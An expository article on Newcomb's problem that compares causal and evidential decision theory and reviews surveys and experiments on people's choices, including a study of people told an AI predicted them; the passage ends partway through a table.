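# Choices in Newcomb experiments that fit neither causal nor evidential decision theory

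## What do causal and evidential decision theory predict in Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and do choose, given what they believe and want. A person can take an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what the person will choose. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing. The person's choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

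The two best-known theories of rational choice disagree about Newcomb's problem. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, and so takes both boxes. Someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and so takes only the opaque box. Offering people the boxes therefore looks like a way to test which theory they follow. Researchers have run versions of this test on people since the 1970s, and more recently on AI language models, and the choices often fit neither theory. Whether a choice really fits neither depends on what each theory implies and under which assumptions.

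### The problem and its origin

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick called it the most consequential party he ever attended, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). He wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and then in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), the article that made it famous. The article describes a being in whose predictions the chooser has "enormous confidence", but doesn't quantify that confidence.

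M is the sum that may be in the opaque box, and t is the sure sum that one-boxers give up. The accuracy r is the probability that the predictor is right, given the act chosen. In the standard version, M is $1,000,000 and t is $1,000.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

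In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. One-boxing is therefore a dominated choice, meaning that it pays less than another choice whatever the hidden fact is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or contains the million, so the chooser knows what the advice would be even without such a friend.

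The record favors taking one box, since nearly everyone who did so left with a million dollars and nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers got rich because the predictor gave them better options to choose from. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer than people in economy, but their tickets did not make them rich. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

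### Two formulas

Both theories score an act by its expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable they are. The dispute is over which probabilities to use as weights. For EDT they are conditional probabilities:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here A is an act, the sum is over the possible states of the world S, and u is the value the agent puts on the outcome of doing A in state S. P(S | A) is the probability the agent would give S after learning that they do A.

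For CDT the weights do not depend on the act:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is a causal hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this version of CDT to David Lewis (1981). The agent weights each hypothesis by how probable they think it is at the time of choosing, and uses the same weights for every act. Other formulations of CDT, some of which use the probability that a state would hold if the agent were to act in a certain way, agree with this one about Newcomb's problem.

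Causal and evidential decision theory usually recommend the same act. Take a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. Both theories reject this reasoning, because studying makes passing more probable by causing it. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions therefore cannot settle the dispute. The theories disagree only where an act is evidence for something it does not cause, which is why experimenters use a set-up as odd as Newcomb's.

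### The two predictions

CDT's prediction takes two lines. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. The act has no influence on the contents, so q is the same for both acts:

U(one-boxing) = qM

U(two-boxing) = q(M + t) + (1 − q)t = qM + t

Two-boxing is better by exactly t for any q. This difference doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy r, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes whether the predictor guesses at random or is almost always right.

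Causal decision theory still favours two-boxing if q shifts as the agent deliberates, as it does when someone leaning towards two boxes comes to suspect an empty one. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow works through a game show with M at $1,000,000, t at $10,000 and a predictor that is right 51% of the time. If b is the contestant's probability that they will take both prizes, then one-boxing has a causal utility of 510,000 − 20,000b and two-boxing has 520,000 − 20,000b. Growing confidence in two-boxing lowers both utilities equally, so the gap stays at $10,000.

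For EDT the accuracy does the work. On learning that they one-box, the agent gives probability r to the million being there. On learning that they two-box, they give it 1 − r. So:

V(one-boxing) = rM

V(two-boxing) = (1 − r)(M + t) + rt = (1 − r)M + t

One-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff when rM > (1 − r)M + t, which simplifies to r > 1/2 + t/(2M). At the standard sums, this threshold is 0.5005.

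| Accuracy r | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | two boxes | two boxes |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | indifferent | two boxes |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | one box | two boxes |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $51,000 | one box | two boxes |

Lewis (1979) remarked that the two theories can disagree even when the agent thinks the predictive process is quite unreliable. The reliability above which evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing depends on the ratio of t to M. An experimenter with a small budget might offer M = $10 and t = $5, which raises this threshold to 0.75. A participant who two-boxes against a predictor with r = 0.7 then follows both theories.

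The derivation assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If its accuracy is r₁ for one-boxers and r₂ for two-boxers, EDT recommends one-boxing when (r₁ + r₂ − 1)M > t. Suppose 95% of people one-box and the predictor always guesses "one box". It is right 95% of the time, but r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0, so a person's choice gives no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both. Neal credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with recognizing in 1975 that high overall accuracy does not determine what EDT recommends. A participant who hears only that the predictor "is usually right" could reasonably take that to mean either overall accuracy or accuracy for each choice.

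### What the predictions assume about the agent

Deriving any of these results from a theory also requires the agent's probabilities and values, which an experimenter has to supply or assume. According to Neal, the situation is a Newcomb problem only if participants meet several conditions. They must believe the description of the set-up, including r, on evidence strong enough that they ignore the chance of being mistaken. Nothing else they know may change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy given their choice. They must care only about the money they get from this one episode, and not about later rounds, other participants or the predictor's finances. They also need time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction.

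The predicted choice can change if any of these assumptions is relaxed. An evidential reasoner who suspects that the predictor is no more accurate than a coin flip will two-box. The threshold of 0.5005 also assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If $1,000 is worth a tenth as much to someone as $1,000,000, the threshold rises to about 0.53.

Unlike EDT's prediction, CDT's does not depend on r or q, but it does depend on the participant believing that their choice has no influence on the contents of the box. Someone who thinks that choosing one box can cause the million to have been put there earlier can follow CDT and still one-box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* treats this belief as a main obstacle to interpreting the earlier experiments. Neal argues that CDT can favour one-boxing even without backward causation. He says near-perfect prediction would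 require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, participants cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one, whose choice does determine what goes in the box. So although accuracy does not appear in the causal formula, very high accuracy can still affect what a thoughtful person believes about how the prediction is made.

One-boxing is evidence that at least one of three things is false of a person: that they follow CDT, that they believe the contents are causally independent of their choice, and that they prefer more money to less. The choice alone does not show which. It also does not show that the person follows EDT, because followers of functional decision theory one-box too. Under that theory, a person chooses as if fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled.

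### Advice and description

Most of the philosophical literature uses the theories as accounts of what a person should do. An experiment on choices tests them as descriptions of what an agent does. These uses are easy to confuse because the formulas are the same. If nine people in ten one-boxed while holding all of the beliefs listed above, CDT would describe their choices poorly. It might still be the right account of rationality, in which case each of those one-boxers would have given up $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when defenders of CDT are asked why one-boxers end up richer, their standard reply is that Newcomb's problem is unusual in that it rewards irrationality.

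The normative theories can also apply to agents who have never heard of them. Gallow reads EDT as at least partly a standard for evaluating whether an act is rational for an agent, even if the agent chose it without reflection.

A strong descriptive claim is that the agent actually weighs outcomes as the formula sets out, while a weak one is only that the agent chooses as if they did. Economists usually make the weak claim, relying on representation theorems, which prove that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some beliefs and values. The person need not actually hold those beliefs. The Stanford entry describes a confused gambler who bets on a coin as if he gave heads a probability of 60%, though the tosses he has seen lead him to put it at 40%. A model fitted to his bets would predict them well but be wrong about what he believes.

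### The smoking lesion and the twin prisoner's dilemma

A single choice between boxes is weak evidence of how a person reasons, so philosophers and experimenters also use cases with the same structure but different scenarios.

In the smoking lesion, smoking does not cause cancer. A gene causes both, so that smoking is evidence of cancer without bringing it about. (Tobacco companies promoted a story of this kind in the 1950s. It is false.) *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attaches numbers. Smoking without cancer is worth 1 and abstaining without cancer 0, while smoking with cancer is worth −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Then:

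V(smoking) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstaining) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

An evidential reasoner abstains from smoking. A causal reasoner smokes, because if the probability of cancer is held fixed at some p, smoking is worth 1 − 10p and abstaining is worth −10p. Many people who are drawn to one-boxing find EDT's recommendation absurd here, since abstaining means giving up a pleasure without reducing anyone's risk of cancer.

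Some defenders of EDT deny that it has this consequence. If the gene works by producing a craving, a person who notices the craving already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds none. Cancer is then equally probable whether they smoke or not, so EDT permits smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Ellery Eells extended it to Newcomb's problem. He argued that if the agent's beliefs and desires explain both the choice and the prediction, and the agent knows those beliefs and desires, the choice gives no further evidence about the prediction, so an evidential reasoner two-boxes too. Gallow answers that people may lack access to their own beliefs and desires, or may not know how these will lead to a choice. That seems right for most participants in an experiment, but it means that EDT's prediction depends on how much people know about their own inclinations, which experimenters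 rarely measure.

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with another player. Two prisoners, held apart, each confess or stay silent. In the textbook's version, a prisoner who confesses gets 5 years if the partner confesses and none if the partner is silent. A prisoner who stays silent gets 8 years if the partner confesses and 1 if the partner is silent too. Confessing means less time in prison whatever the partner does, so a causal reasoner confesses. Now suppose the partner is a copy of the prisoner, or someone who reasons in the same way, and the probability that both act alike is 0.8. The expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years given confession and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years given silence, so an evidential reasoner stays silent. With these sentences, EDT favours silence whenever the probability of a match is above two thirds.

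Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoners' dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis later argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two are the same problem and differ only in inessential details. Each prisoner's partner serves as the predictor, the partner's silence corresponds to the million, and the years saved by confessing correspond to the thousand. This helps experimenters because a person who is likely to reason as the participant does is much easier to find than a being with enormous powers of prediction.

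### Good news and good choices

Causal decision theorists accept a second use for the function V, which is to measure how glad an agent should be to learn that they had performed an act. The philosopher James Joyce calls this the act's auspiciousness and contrasts it with its efficacy, its value as a thing to choose. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic statement, saw no effective difference between the two, because a deliberating agent decides what the news about their act will be. For Joyce, the difference explains why people feel torn in front of the boxes, since auspiciousness favors taking one box while efficacy favors taking both. He holds that efficacy should determine what to do.

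Suppose a causal reasoner wakes up after the experiment with no memory of it, but knows that they made a choice and that the predictor has an accuracy of 0.95. They should hope to learn that they one-boxed, because they could then expect $950,000, compared with $51,000 if they two-boxed. Yet they would two-box again if offered the same boxes. Gallow says that a person should sometimes be distressed to learn that they are choosing rationally.

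Experimenters can get a second measurement by adding one question about this news preference, meaning what a person would rather learn they had chosen, as opposed to what they choose. An evidential reasoner one-boxes and hopes to learn that they one-boxed. A causal reasoner two-boxes but also hopes to learn that they one-boxed. Someone who two-boxes and would rather learn that they two-boxed fits neither theory, unless they think the predictor is close to guessing, in which case two-boxing is both the better news and the better choice.

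### How behaviour can fit neither theory

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem is highly accurate, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, so either choice fits one of the theories. In some variants, one-boxing fits neither. If the predictor's accuracy is r = 0.5, one-boxing gives up $1,000 without affecting what is in the opaque box or providing evidence that it contains more money. The same is true when the opaque box is open and its contents are visible, because the choice then provides no further evidence about what is inside. In both cases, both theories recommend taking both boxes, assuming the person wants the money and believes what they see.

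Two choices can together fit neither theory even when each fits one of them. Suppose someone accepts a probability of 0.8 that the predictor has foreseen their choice, and the same probability that their fellow prisoner will act as they do. Under EDT they would one-box and stay silent, and under CDT they would two-box and confess. If they care only about their own money and their own years in prison, one-boxing and then confessing is inconsistent with both theories. One-boxing and then smoking in the lesion case is weaker evidence of such an inconsistency, because the tickle defence may justify smoking for an evidential reasoner.

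The remaining kind of failure occurs when choices change with the wording of a single problem. For example, with M, t and r unchanged, participants might choose differently when one option is described as "leave the thousand" instead of "take only the opaque box". An indifferent agent could switch without violating either theory, but a causal reasoner is never indifferent when t is above zero, and an evidential reasoner is indifferent only at the threshold. At r = 0.95, the two acts differ by $899,000 in news value, so a new wording can reverse an evidential reasoner's choice only by changing what they believe about the predictor or what they want from the boxes. An experimenter who has asked about neither cannot tell whether the wording did this.

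## What do people say they would choose?

Most people who have answered Newcomb's problem did so hypothetically. Most of the magazine readers and forum members who answered said they would take one box, while professional philosophers leaned towards taking both. Two experiments that used nearly the same story found opposite majorities.

### Letters, polls and a small early study

Nozick, the first to ask, put the puzzle to many friends and students, who "seem to divide almost evenly", as he wrote in a passage that Slate quotes. A much larger response came after Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973. Nozick analyzed the readers' letters, and his analysis makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking only the opaque box, 37 favored taking both,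 five recommended some form of cheating, and 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Gardner came to a view similar to that of the last group, holding in a 1986 addendum that no such predictor could exist, according to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026).

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a larger tally for the same readers, with 483 of 652 one-boxing. In the 1974 column, though, a similar number refers to the length of the letters Nozick had to read, which ran to more than 650 pages. The one-boxing shares are close, at 74% in the larger tally and 71% among Nozick's correspondents who picked one of the two options.

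These readers were not a random sample, and they had just read an argument for each side. But they gave reasons, which most later studies did not collect, and those reasons show that a choice reveals little about the theory behind it. Many one-boxers calculated that they would take one box if the predictor's accuracy was at least 0.5005, which is effectively evidential reasoning. Some readers said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor had not yet made its prediction when they started thinking about the problem, and would take both boxes otherwise. A causal reasoner could agree with that. Several others thought that a real case of this kind might force us to accept backward causation, and someone who accepts it can one-box on causal grounds.

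The two-boxers also differed among themselves. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov would take both boxes to show his support for free will, though he expected the opaque one to be empty. His choice matches CDT, but he was not after the extra $1,000. One reader, Ralph Goodrich of Colorado, would take only the box with $1,000 in it. If he wanted money, his choice fits neither theory, because taking both boxes would give him the same $1,000 and some chance of the million.

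MacCrimmon and Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants one-boxed. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 99%. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* adds that these participants may have thought their choice could cause the earlier prediction.

The PhilPapers surveys ask philosophers which answer they "accept or lean toward", which is more a question about what is rational than about what they would do themselves. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares the first of these surveys with a 2012 poll of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. The percentages below leave out everyone who did not pick a side.

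| Respondents | One box | Two boxes | One-boxing among those who picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* letters | 89 | 37 | 71% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants | 17 | 2 | 89% |
| Philosophy undergraduates | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty | 198 | 292 | 40% |
| Specialists in decision theory | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| LessWrong members | 726 | 78 | 90% |

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and about 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, so two-boxing still had a modest lead.

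Two-boxing is more common among faculty than undergraduates, and most common among specialists. Training could produce this pattern, and so could selection, if people who find the causal argument convincing are more likely to stay in the field. On LessWrong the influence favored one-boxing, since nearly all of the forum's posts on decision theory had argued for it or assumed it. Hedging doesn't seem to explain the forum members' choices. Someone unsure which theory is right might one-box because being wrong costs $1,000 and being right gains a million, but most respondents to a follow-up poll put their confidence in one-boxing at 99% or more.

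Those percentages leave out people who gave some other answer, who made up 47% of faculty and 65% of undergraduates in the first PhilPapers survey. A study that offers only two options will count such people as one-boxers or two-boxers, whatever they think of the question.

Comments under the LessWrong comparison also show that some people's answers change easily. One commenter would one-box at the standard stakes. Asked about an opaque box that might hold only $1,500, with a predictor that had been right 999 times in 1,000, the commenter switched to two boxes, then switched back in an edit. At those stakes EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.83, and 0.999 is well above that, so someone who cared only about money and kept the first two answers would have fitted neither theory.

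### Two experiments with opposite majorities

In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) report two online experiments with US residents. They wanted to use a larger sample than the earlier experiments had, tell a story that gave people less reason to suspect backward causation, leave out the arguments for either side, and check that participants understood the payoffs.

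In their version of Newcomb's problem, a game-show host offers a contestant $1,000, which the contestant can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted the contestant's choice. If it predicted a refusal, $1 million went into the contestant's bank account; otherwise, nothing did. The contestant cannot check the account before choosing. The machine has made 2 million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it corresponds to two-boxing.

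After choosing, participants imagined waking up after a hard night out, unable for a moment to remember their decision. They then chose between the same two answers to the question "What would you prefer to learn that you had done?", which measured their news preference.

In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85%) one-boxed. In the second, 31 of 92 (34%) did. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a drop of 51 percentage points between groups of this size.

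Both figures describe only the participants who remained after exclusions. The first experiment excluded 244 of its 343 participants, and the second excluded 228 of 320, about 71% each time. To be included, participants had to follow the instructions, pass attention checks and answer every comprehension question correctly. Some of those questions were about a separate scenario, in which a patient cannot remember whether they have already taken a pill that causes days of pain or, in another version, pleasure. Anyone who answered a question about the pill incorrectly was excluded, even if they understood the game show perfectly.

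Screening for understanding makes sense, because both theories make predictions only for someone who accepts the description of the problem. But it means we can learn little from the majorities about everyone who signed up. The one-boxing rate would have been 24% in the first experiment if every excluded person had two-boxed, and 81% in the second if every excluded person had one-boxed. Neither extreme is likely, but enough people were excluded that including them could have reversed either majority.

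The pill story tested for future bias, a preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures in the future. Two-boxers often argue that the money is already in place and they can't affect it, which resembles the thought that a past pain no longer counts. Greene and colleagues therefore expected more future bias among two-boxers. They found no association, so two-boxing doesn't seem to come from a general habit of discounting the past. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers were future-biased. In the second, the figures were 38% and 42%.

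### What could have reversed the majority

The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. The story had a new sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive and bases its prediction on that information. There were four comprehension questions about the payoffs instead of two. The researchers also recruited participants on Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website where people do small paid tasks.

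All three changed at once, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. Greene and colleagues think the extra questions account for most of the difference. The two questions in the first experiment covered only the cases in which the machine is right, where refusing brings a million and accepting brings a thousand. Answering them may have focused people on that comparison, which favors refusing. The second experiment also asked what happens when the machine is wrong. Working out those cases makes it easier to see that the million is either in the account or not, whatever the contestant now does. Shafir and Tversky had included an explanation similar to the added sentence in 1992 and still found 65% one-boxing.

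That comparison is suggestive, but Shafir and Tversky had 40 participants and used a different story. An experiment that varied the sentence and the questions separately, and recruited everyone from one platform, would give a clearer answer.

The extra questions may also have changed who stayed in the sample. Someone who misread the story as a plain offer of a million for refusing or a thousand for accepting would answer both questions in the first experiment correctly and then refuse. Refusing would be the right choice under any theory if the offer worked that way. The same person would probably fail the questions in the second experiment, because a plain offer doesn't involve a machine that can make a mistake. So part of the shift could come from excluding people who misunderstood the problem, rather than from anyone changing their mind. The similar exclusion rates don't rule this out,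 since the two platforms' participants may differ in how carefully they read.

On either account, the result makes it harder to infer people's decision theory from their choice in a Newcomb problem. The payoffs and the machine's record were the same in both experiments. If participants believed what they read and cared about the money, CDT would predict the same choice in both experiments, and so would EDT.

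### Comparing choices with news preferences

The news question gives a second way to test the theories. If a machine has made 2 million predictions without an error, a contestant should put the chance of an error next time at about one in two million. They could then expect about $1,000,000 if they learned that they had refused the thousand, and about $1,000.50 if they learned that they had taken it. Someone who wants money should therefore hope to learn that they refused, whichever theory they follow. The theories differ only on what to choose. Together, the two questions allow four possible pairs of answers.

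| Choice | Would prefer to learn | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Theory that predicts the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (one-box) | Refused | 76 | 30 | EDT |
| Take (two-box) | Refused | 6 | 5 | CDT |
| Take (two-box) | Took | 9 | 56 | Neither |
| Refuse (one-box) | Took | 8 | 1 | Neither |

In the first experiment, 17 of the 99 people (17%) gave answers that neither causal nor evidential decision theory predicts, as did 57 of the 92 (62%) in the second. These totals are calculated from the published counts, since Greene and colleagues do not sort participants by theory in this way. Greene and colleagues had expected two-boxers to hope to learn that they had refused the thousand, as causal decision theorists such as Joyce say they should, but most two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken it.

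Two-boxing rose from 15 people in the first experiment to 61 in the second, but the number who gave both answers that CDT predicts went from 6 to 5. Nearly all of the additional two-boxers would also be glad to hear that they had two-boxed.

The label "EDT" in the table can also mislead, because a follower of functional decision theory would give the same two answers, and so would a causal reasoner who believed that refusing makes the machine pay. The answers of the 76 people in that row of the first experiment are therefore consistent with EDT, but they are not good evidence that these people follow it.

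### Other readings of the news answers

Some of the 62% of participants who appear to fit neither theory may have doubted the story or misunderstood the news question.

Participants may have doubted the machine. If they thought it was only guessing, the largest group in the second experiment fits both theories. The doubt would have to be severe, though. Suppose a participant gives probability p to the machine working as described and otherwise thinks it is guessing. The participant then expects it to be right with probability 0.5 + 0.5p. Taking the thousand is better news only if that figure is below 0.5005, which requires p to be under 0.1%. Less doubt is needed if the value of money grows more slowly than the amount. For someone to whom $1,000 is worth a tenth as much as $1,000,000, p can be as high as about 5%, and a survey participant could plausibly be 95% sure that a flawless prediction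 machine is nonsense. One LessWrong commenter gave suspicion of a trick as a reason for taking both boxes.

Any explanation based on doubt must also account for this group's growth from 9 people to 56. The added sentence describes an ordinary way of making predictions, which could have made the machine more believable or its perfect record less believable. The questions about mistakes may have led participants to think that mistakes are common. Neither experiment asked participants how often they thought the machine would be right, which would have tested this.

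People may also have answered the news question to be consistent with their choice. It came straight after the choice and offered the same two answers. In the first experiment 85 of 99 people gave the same answer twice, and in the second 86 of 92 did. A participant who has just decided to take the thousand may hear the second question as asking whether they stand by that decision. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes a comparable effect in research on future bias by Caruso and colleagues. When each person saw only a past or only a future stretch of boring work, the two groups valued it differently, but people who saw both made their answers consistent. Asking people the news question before they choose would show how much of the agreement comes from the order of the questions.

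Wanting to agree with oneself cannot fully explain these answers, because two-boxers in the first experiment agreed with themselves much less often. Six of those 15 hoped for news of a refusal, compared with 5 of 61 in the second experiment. But 15 people is a small group, and they had passed different comprehension questions.

The wording of the question allows a third reading. In *Three kinds of preference*, Schwarz distinguishes a causal notion of preference from an evidential one and finds both useful. "What would you prefer to learn that you had done?" is meant to elicit the evidential kind, but a causal reasoner could read it causally and think that, whatever is in the account, it would be better to have taken the thousand as well. That person follows CDT but is still counted in a row marked "neither". If many participants read the question this way, it measured their choice a second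 time and gave no information about their news preference.

An upper estimate is that 57 of 92 people fit neither theory on this test. Most of them would fit one of the theories only if they strongly doubted the machine or understood the question differently, and the experiments measured neither.

### When a strong correlation looks like a cause

Greene and colleagues suggest that people one-box because of a heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats two things as causally connected whenever the correlation between them is extremely strong. Given the machine's record, refusing and receiving a million go together almost perfectly, so people act as if refusing caused the million. They can do this even if they would deny believing in backward causation when asked. On this account, the questions about the machine's mistakes weaken the shortcut by showing that the choice and the money don't always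 go together.

The heuristic explains one-boxing well and would also account for people who refuse the thousand and hope to have refused it. It doesn't easily explain the largest group in the second experiment. Those participants took the thousand, so by this explanation they were no longer following the heuristic. If they then reasoned causally and still trusted the machine, they should have hoped to learn that they had refused. Only 5 of the 61 did.

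This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that people's intuitive judgments are in line with causal decision theory (CDT). CDT recommends one-boxing where the choice causes the payment and two-boxing where it doesn't, and the paper argues that participants one-boxed when they tacitly saw a causal connection and two-boxed when they no longer saw it. This could explain the choices, but the experiments did not ask participants whether refusing could affect the money, so the causal assumption is inferred from their refusals. If every refusal counts as evidence of such an assumption, no one-boxer could ever count against CDT. Some people also kept using the shortcut, since a third of those in the second experiment refused even after correctly working out what happens when the machine is wrong.

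People might also two-box out of a simpler habit. After going through all four outcomes, they may notice that taking the thousand pays more in each case and stop there. CDT supports choosing this way only when the choice has no influence on which case is actual. A student who decides she needn't study because she will either pass or fail makes the same comparison, even though studying affects whether she passes. The game-show results fit both causal reasoning and this habit. Giving participants a problem like the student's, with the same four-outcome questions, would help tell the two explanations apart.

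### From popular intuition to a theory of rational choice

Greene and colleagues apply their results to two arguments. One is that there is a reason to adopt EDT because most people one-box, one-boxing reveals an evidential intuition, and a widely shared intuition about decisions is a reason to adopt a theory that vindicates it. If familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between EDT and causal decision theory, as Horwich argued, it is more tempting to treat popular verdicts on Newcomb's problem itself as evidence.

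Based on its second experiment, the paper rejects the claim that most people one-box. This seems too quick, because that experiment is one sample of 92 people, and the first experiment, the magazine letters and the two earlier studies all had one-boxing majorities. A safer objection is that the claim can't be settled until someone specifies the wording, the comprehension questions and who is asked.

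The inference from one-boxing to an evidential intuition looks even weaker, although Joyce and some other causal decision theorists accept it. One-boxers might be following another theory or, as Dilip Ninan suggests, giving some small credence to the idea that their choice affects what is in the boxes. Likewise, a two-boxing majority would not reveal a causal intuition if most of its members would also be pleased to learn that they had two-boxed.

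Decision theorists also disagree about whether popular verdicts should count at all. Nozick later argued for combining causal and evidential considerations in a single theory, partly because Newcomb's problem elicits both intuitions. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that it is a mistake to use a verdict about what to do to justify claims about how to decide. He thinks people still make this mistake when they use reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and verdicts until they fit together. He adds that, because intuitions differ between people, this method seems to imply that there are no objective facts about which decision theory is right, a conclusion he considers plausible but not likely. Someone who accepts the method would still have to decide which of two conflicting majorities' verdict to use.

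The second argument rests on the premise that CDT is correct. If it is, people should two-box, so if most people one-box, most people choose wrongly. Greene and colleagues reply that one-boxers only seem to choose wrongly, because they are assuming a causal connection, and CDT would recommend one-boxing if the connection were real. How far this excuses them depends on whether they believe there is a connection or merely act as though there were one. If they believe it, their choice is reasonable given that belief, and their mistake is believing something the story gives them little reason to believe. If they merely act as though there were a connection, which is closer to how Greene and colleagues describe the heuristic, then refusing the thousand goes against what they actually believe, and they have chosen wrongly by CDT's standard.

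## What do people choose when a machine predicts them and the money is real?

Greene and colleagues asked participants to imagine winning a million dollars, but didn't ask how accurate they thought the machine was. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, paid people according to their choices and asked many of them about accuracy. Between 41% and 45% one-boxed when told that an AI had predicted their choice. At the average accuracy participants reported, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking two boxes.

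### A sure dollar and a possible three

Naito and Shirado ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people. In the main task, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants took Box B alone or both boxes, and kept the money on top of a $3 fee for about 15 minutes' work. They read that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted one-boxing and was empty otherwise, and that its contents could no longer change.

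Naito and Shirado did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, because they wanted to see how people's own ideas about AI would guide their choices. The AI made no real predictions. In Study 1, they programmed it to predict one-boxing for everyone, so one-boxers received $3 and two-boxers received $4.

The comparison groups faced the same payoffs, but a random device determined what went into Box B. In Study 1, the device was a picker wheel, while the AI group saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. In Study 2, half of each group interacted with the system before choosing. In the AI group, these participants exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was instructed to make them feel understood and to end by claiming to know what they would do next. In the comparison group, they watched ten trial draws.

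| Study | What filled Box B, as described to participants | Group size | One-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random wheel | 100 | 26.0% |
| 1 | AI | 100 | 41.0% |
| 2 | Random generator | about 150 | 15.3% |
| 2 | Random generator, after trial draws | about 150 | 15.3% |
| 2 | AI | about 150 | 45.0% |
| 2 | AI, after a chat | about 150 | 42.0% |

The chat made no detectable difference, so people only needed to read that an AI had made a prediction, not to feel that it had studied them.

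Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that AI framing multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Calculated from the published percentages, the odds ratio is about 2.0 in Study 1 and 4.3 in Study 2, and sampling error alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. The ratios differ because the one-boxing rate in the random groups was 26% in Study 1 but only 15% in Study 2, while the rate under AI framing hardly changed.

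According to the paper, one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Both figures come from the 42.9% of people under AI framing who one-boxed and so gave up a dollar. The group loses 42.9% of its possible earnings if Box B is always empty and everyone could have had $1, and 10.7% if it is always full and everyone could have had $4. Counting the dollar as a loss means holding Box B's contents fixed, as a causal reasoner would. That is correct here because the contents did not depend on anyone's choice, though participants had no way of knowing this.

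### What the theories recommend at the reported accuracy

With t at $1 and M at $3, EDT's threshold for one-boxing rises to 1/2 + 1/6, or two thirds. CDT still recommends two-boxing.

In Study 2, participants estimated the predictions' accuracy after choosing but before learning what they had won. They imagined playing the task 100 times, starting fresh each time, and said how often the AI would predict "the same choice you selected". The average answer was 62.1 in the AI group that did not chat and 62.9 in the group that did. In the random groups it was 50.4 and 49.7, so on average people understood that a random device does no better than chance.

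If r is 0.62 and each dollar is worth as much as the last, then:

V(one-boxing) = 0.62 × $3 = $1.86

V(two-boxing) = 0.38 × $3 + $1 = $2.14

| Accuracy r | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $1.50 | $2.50 | two boxes | two boxes |
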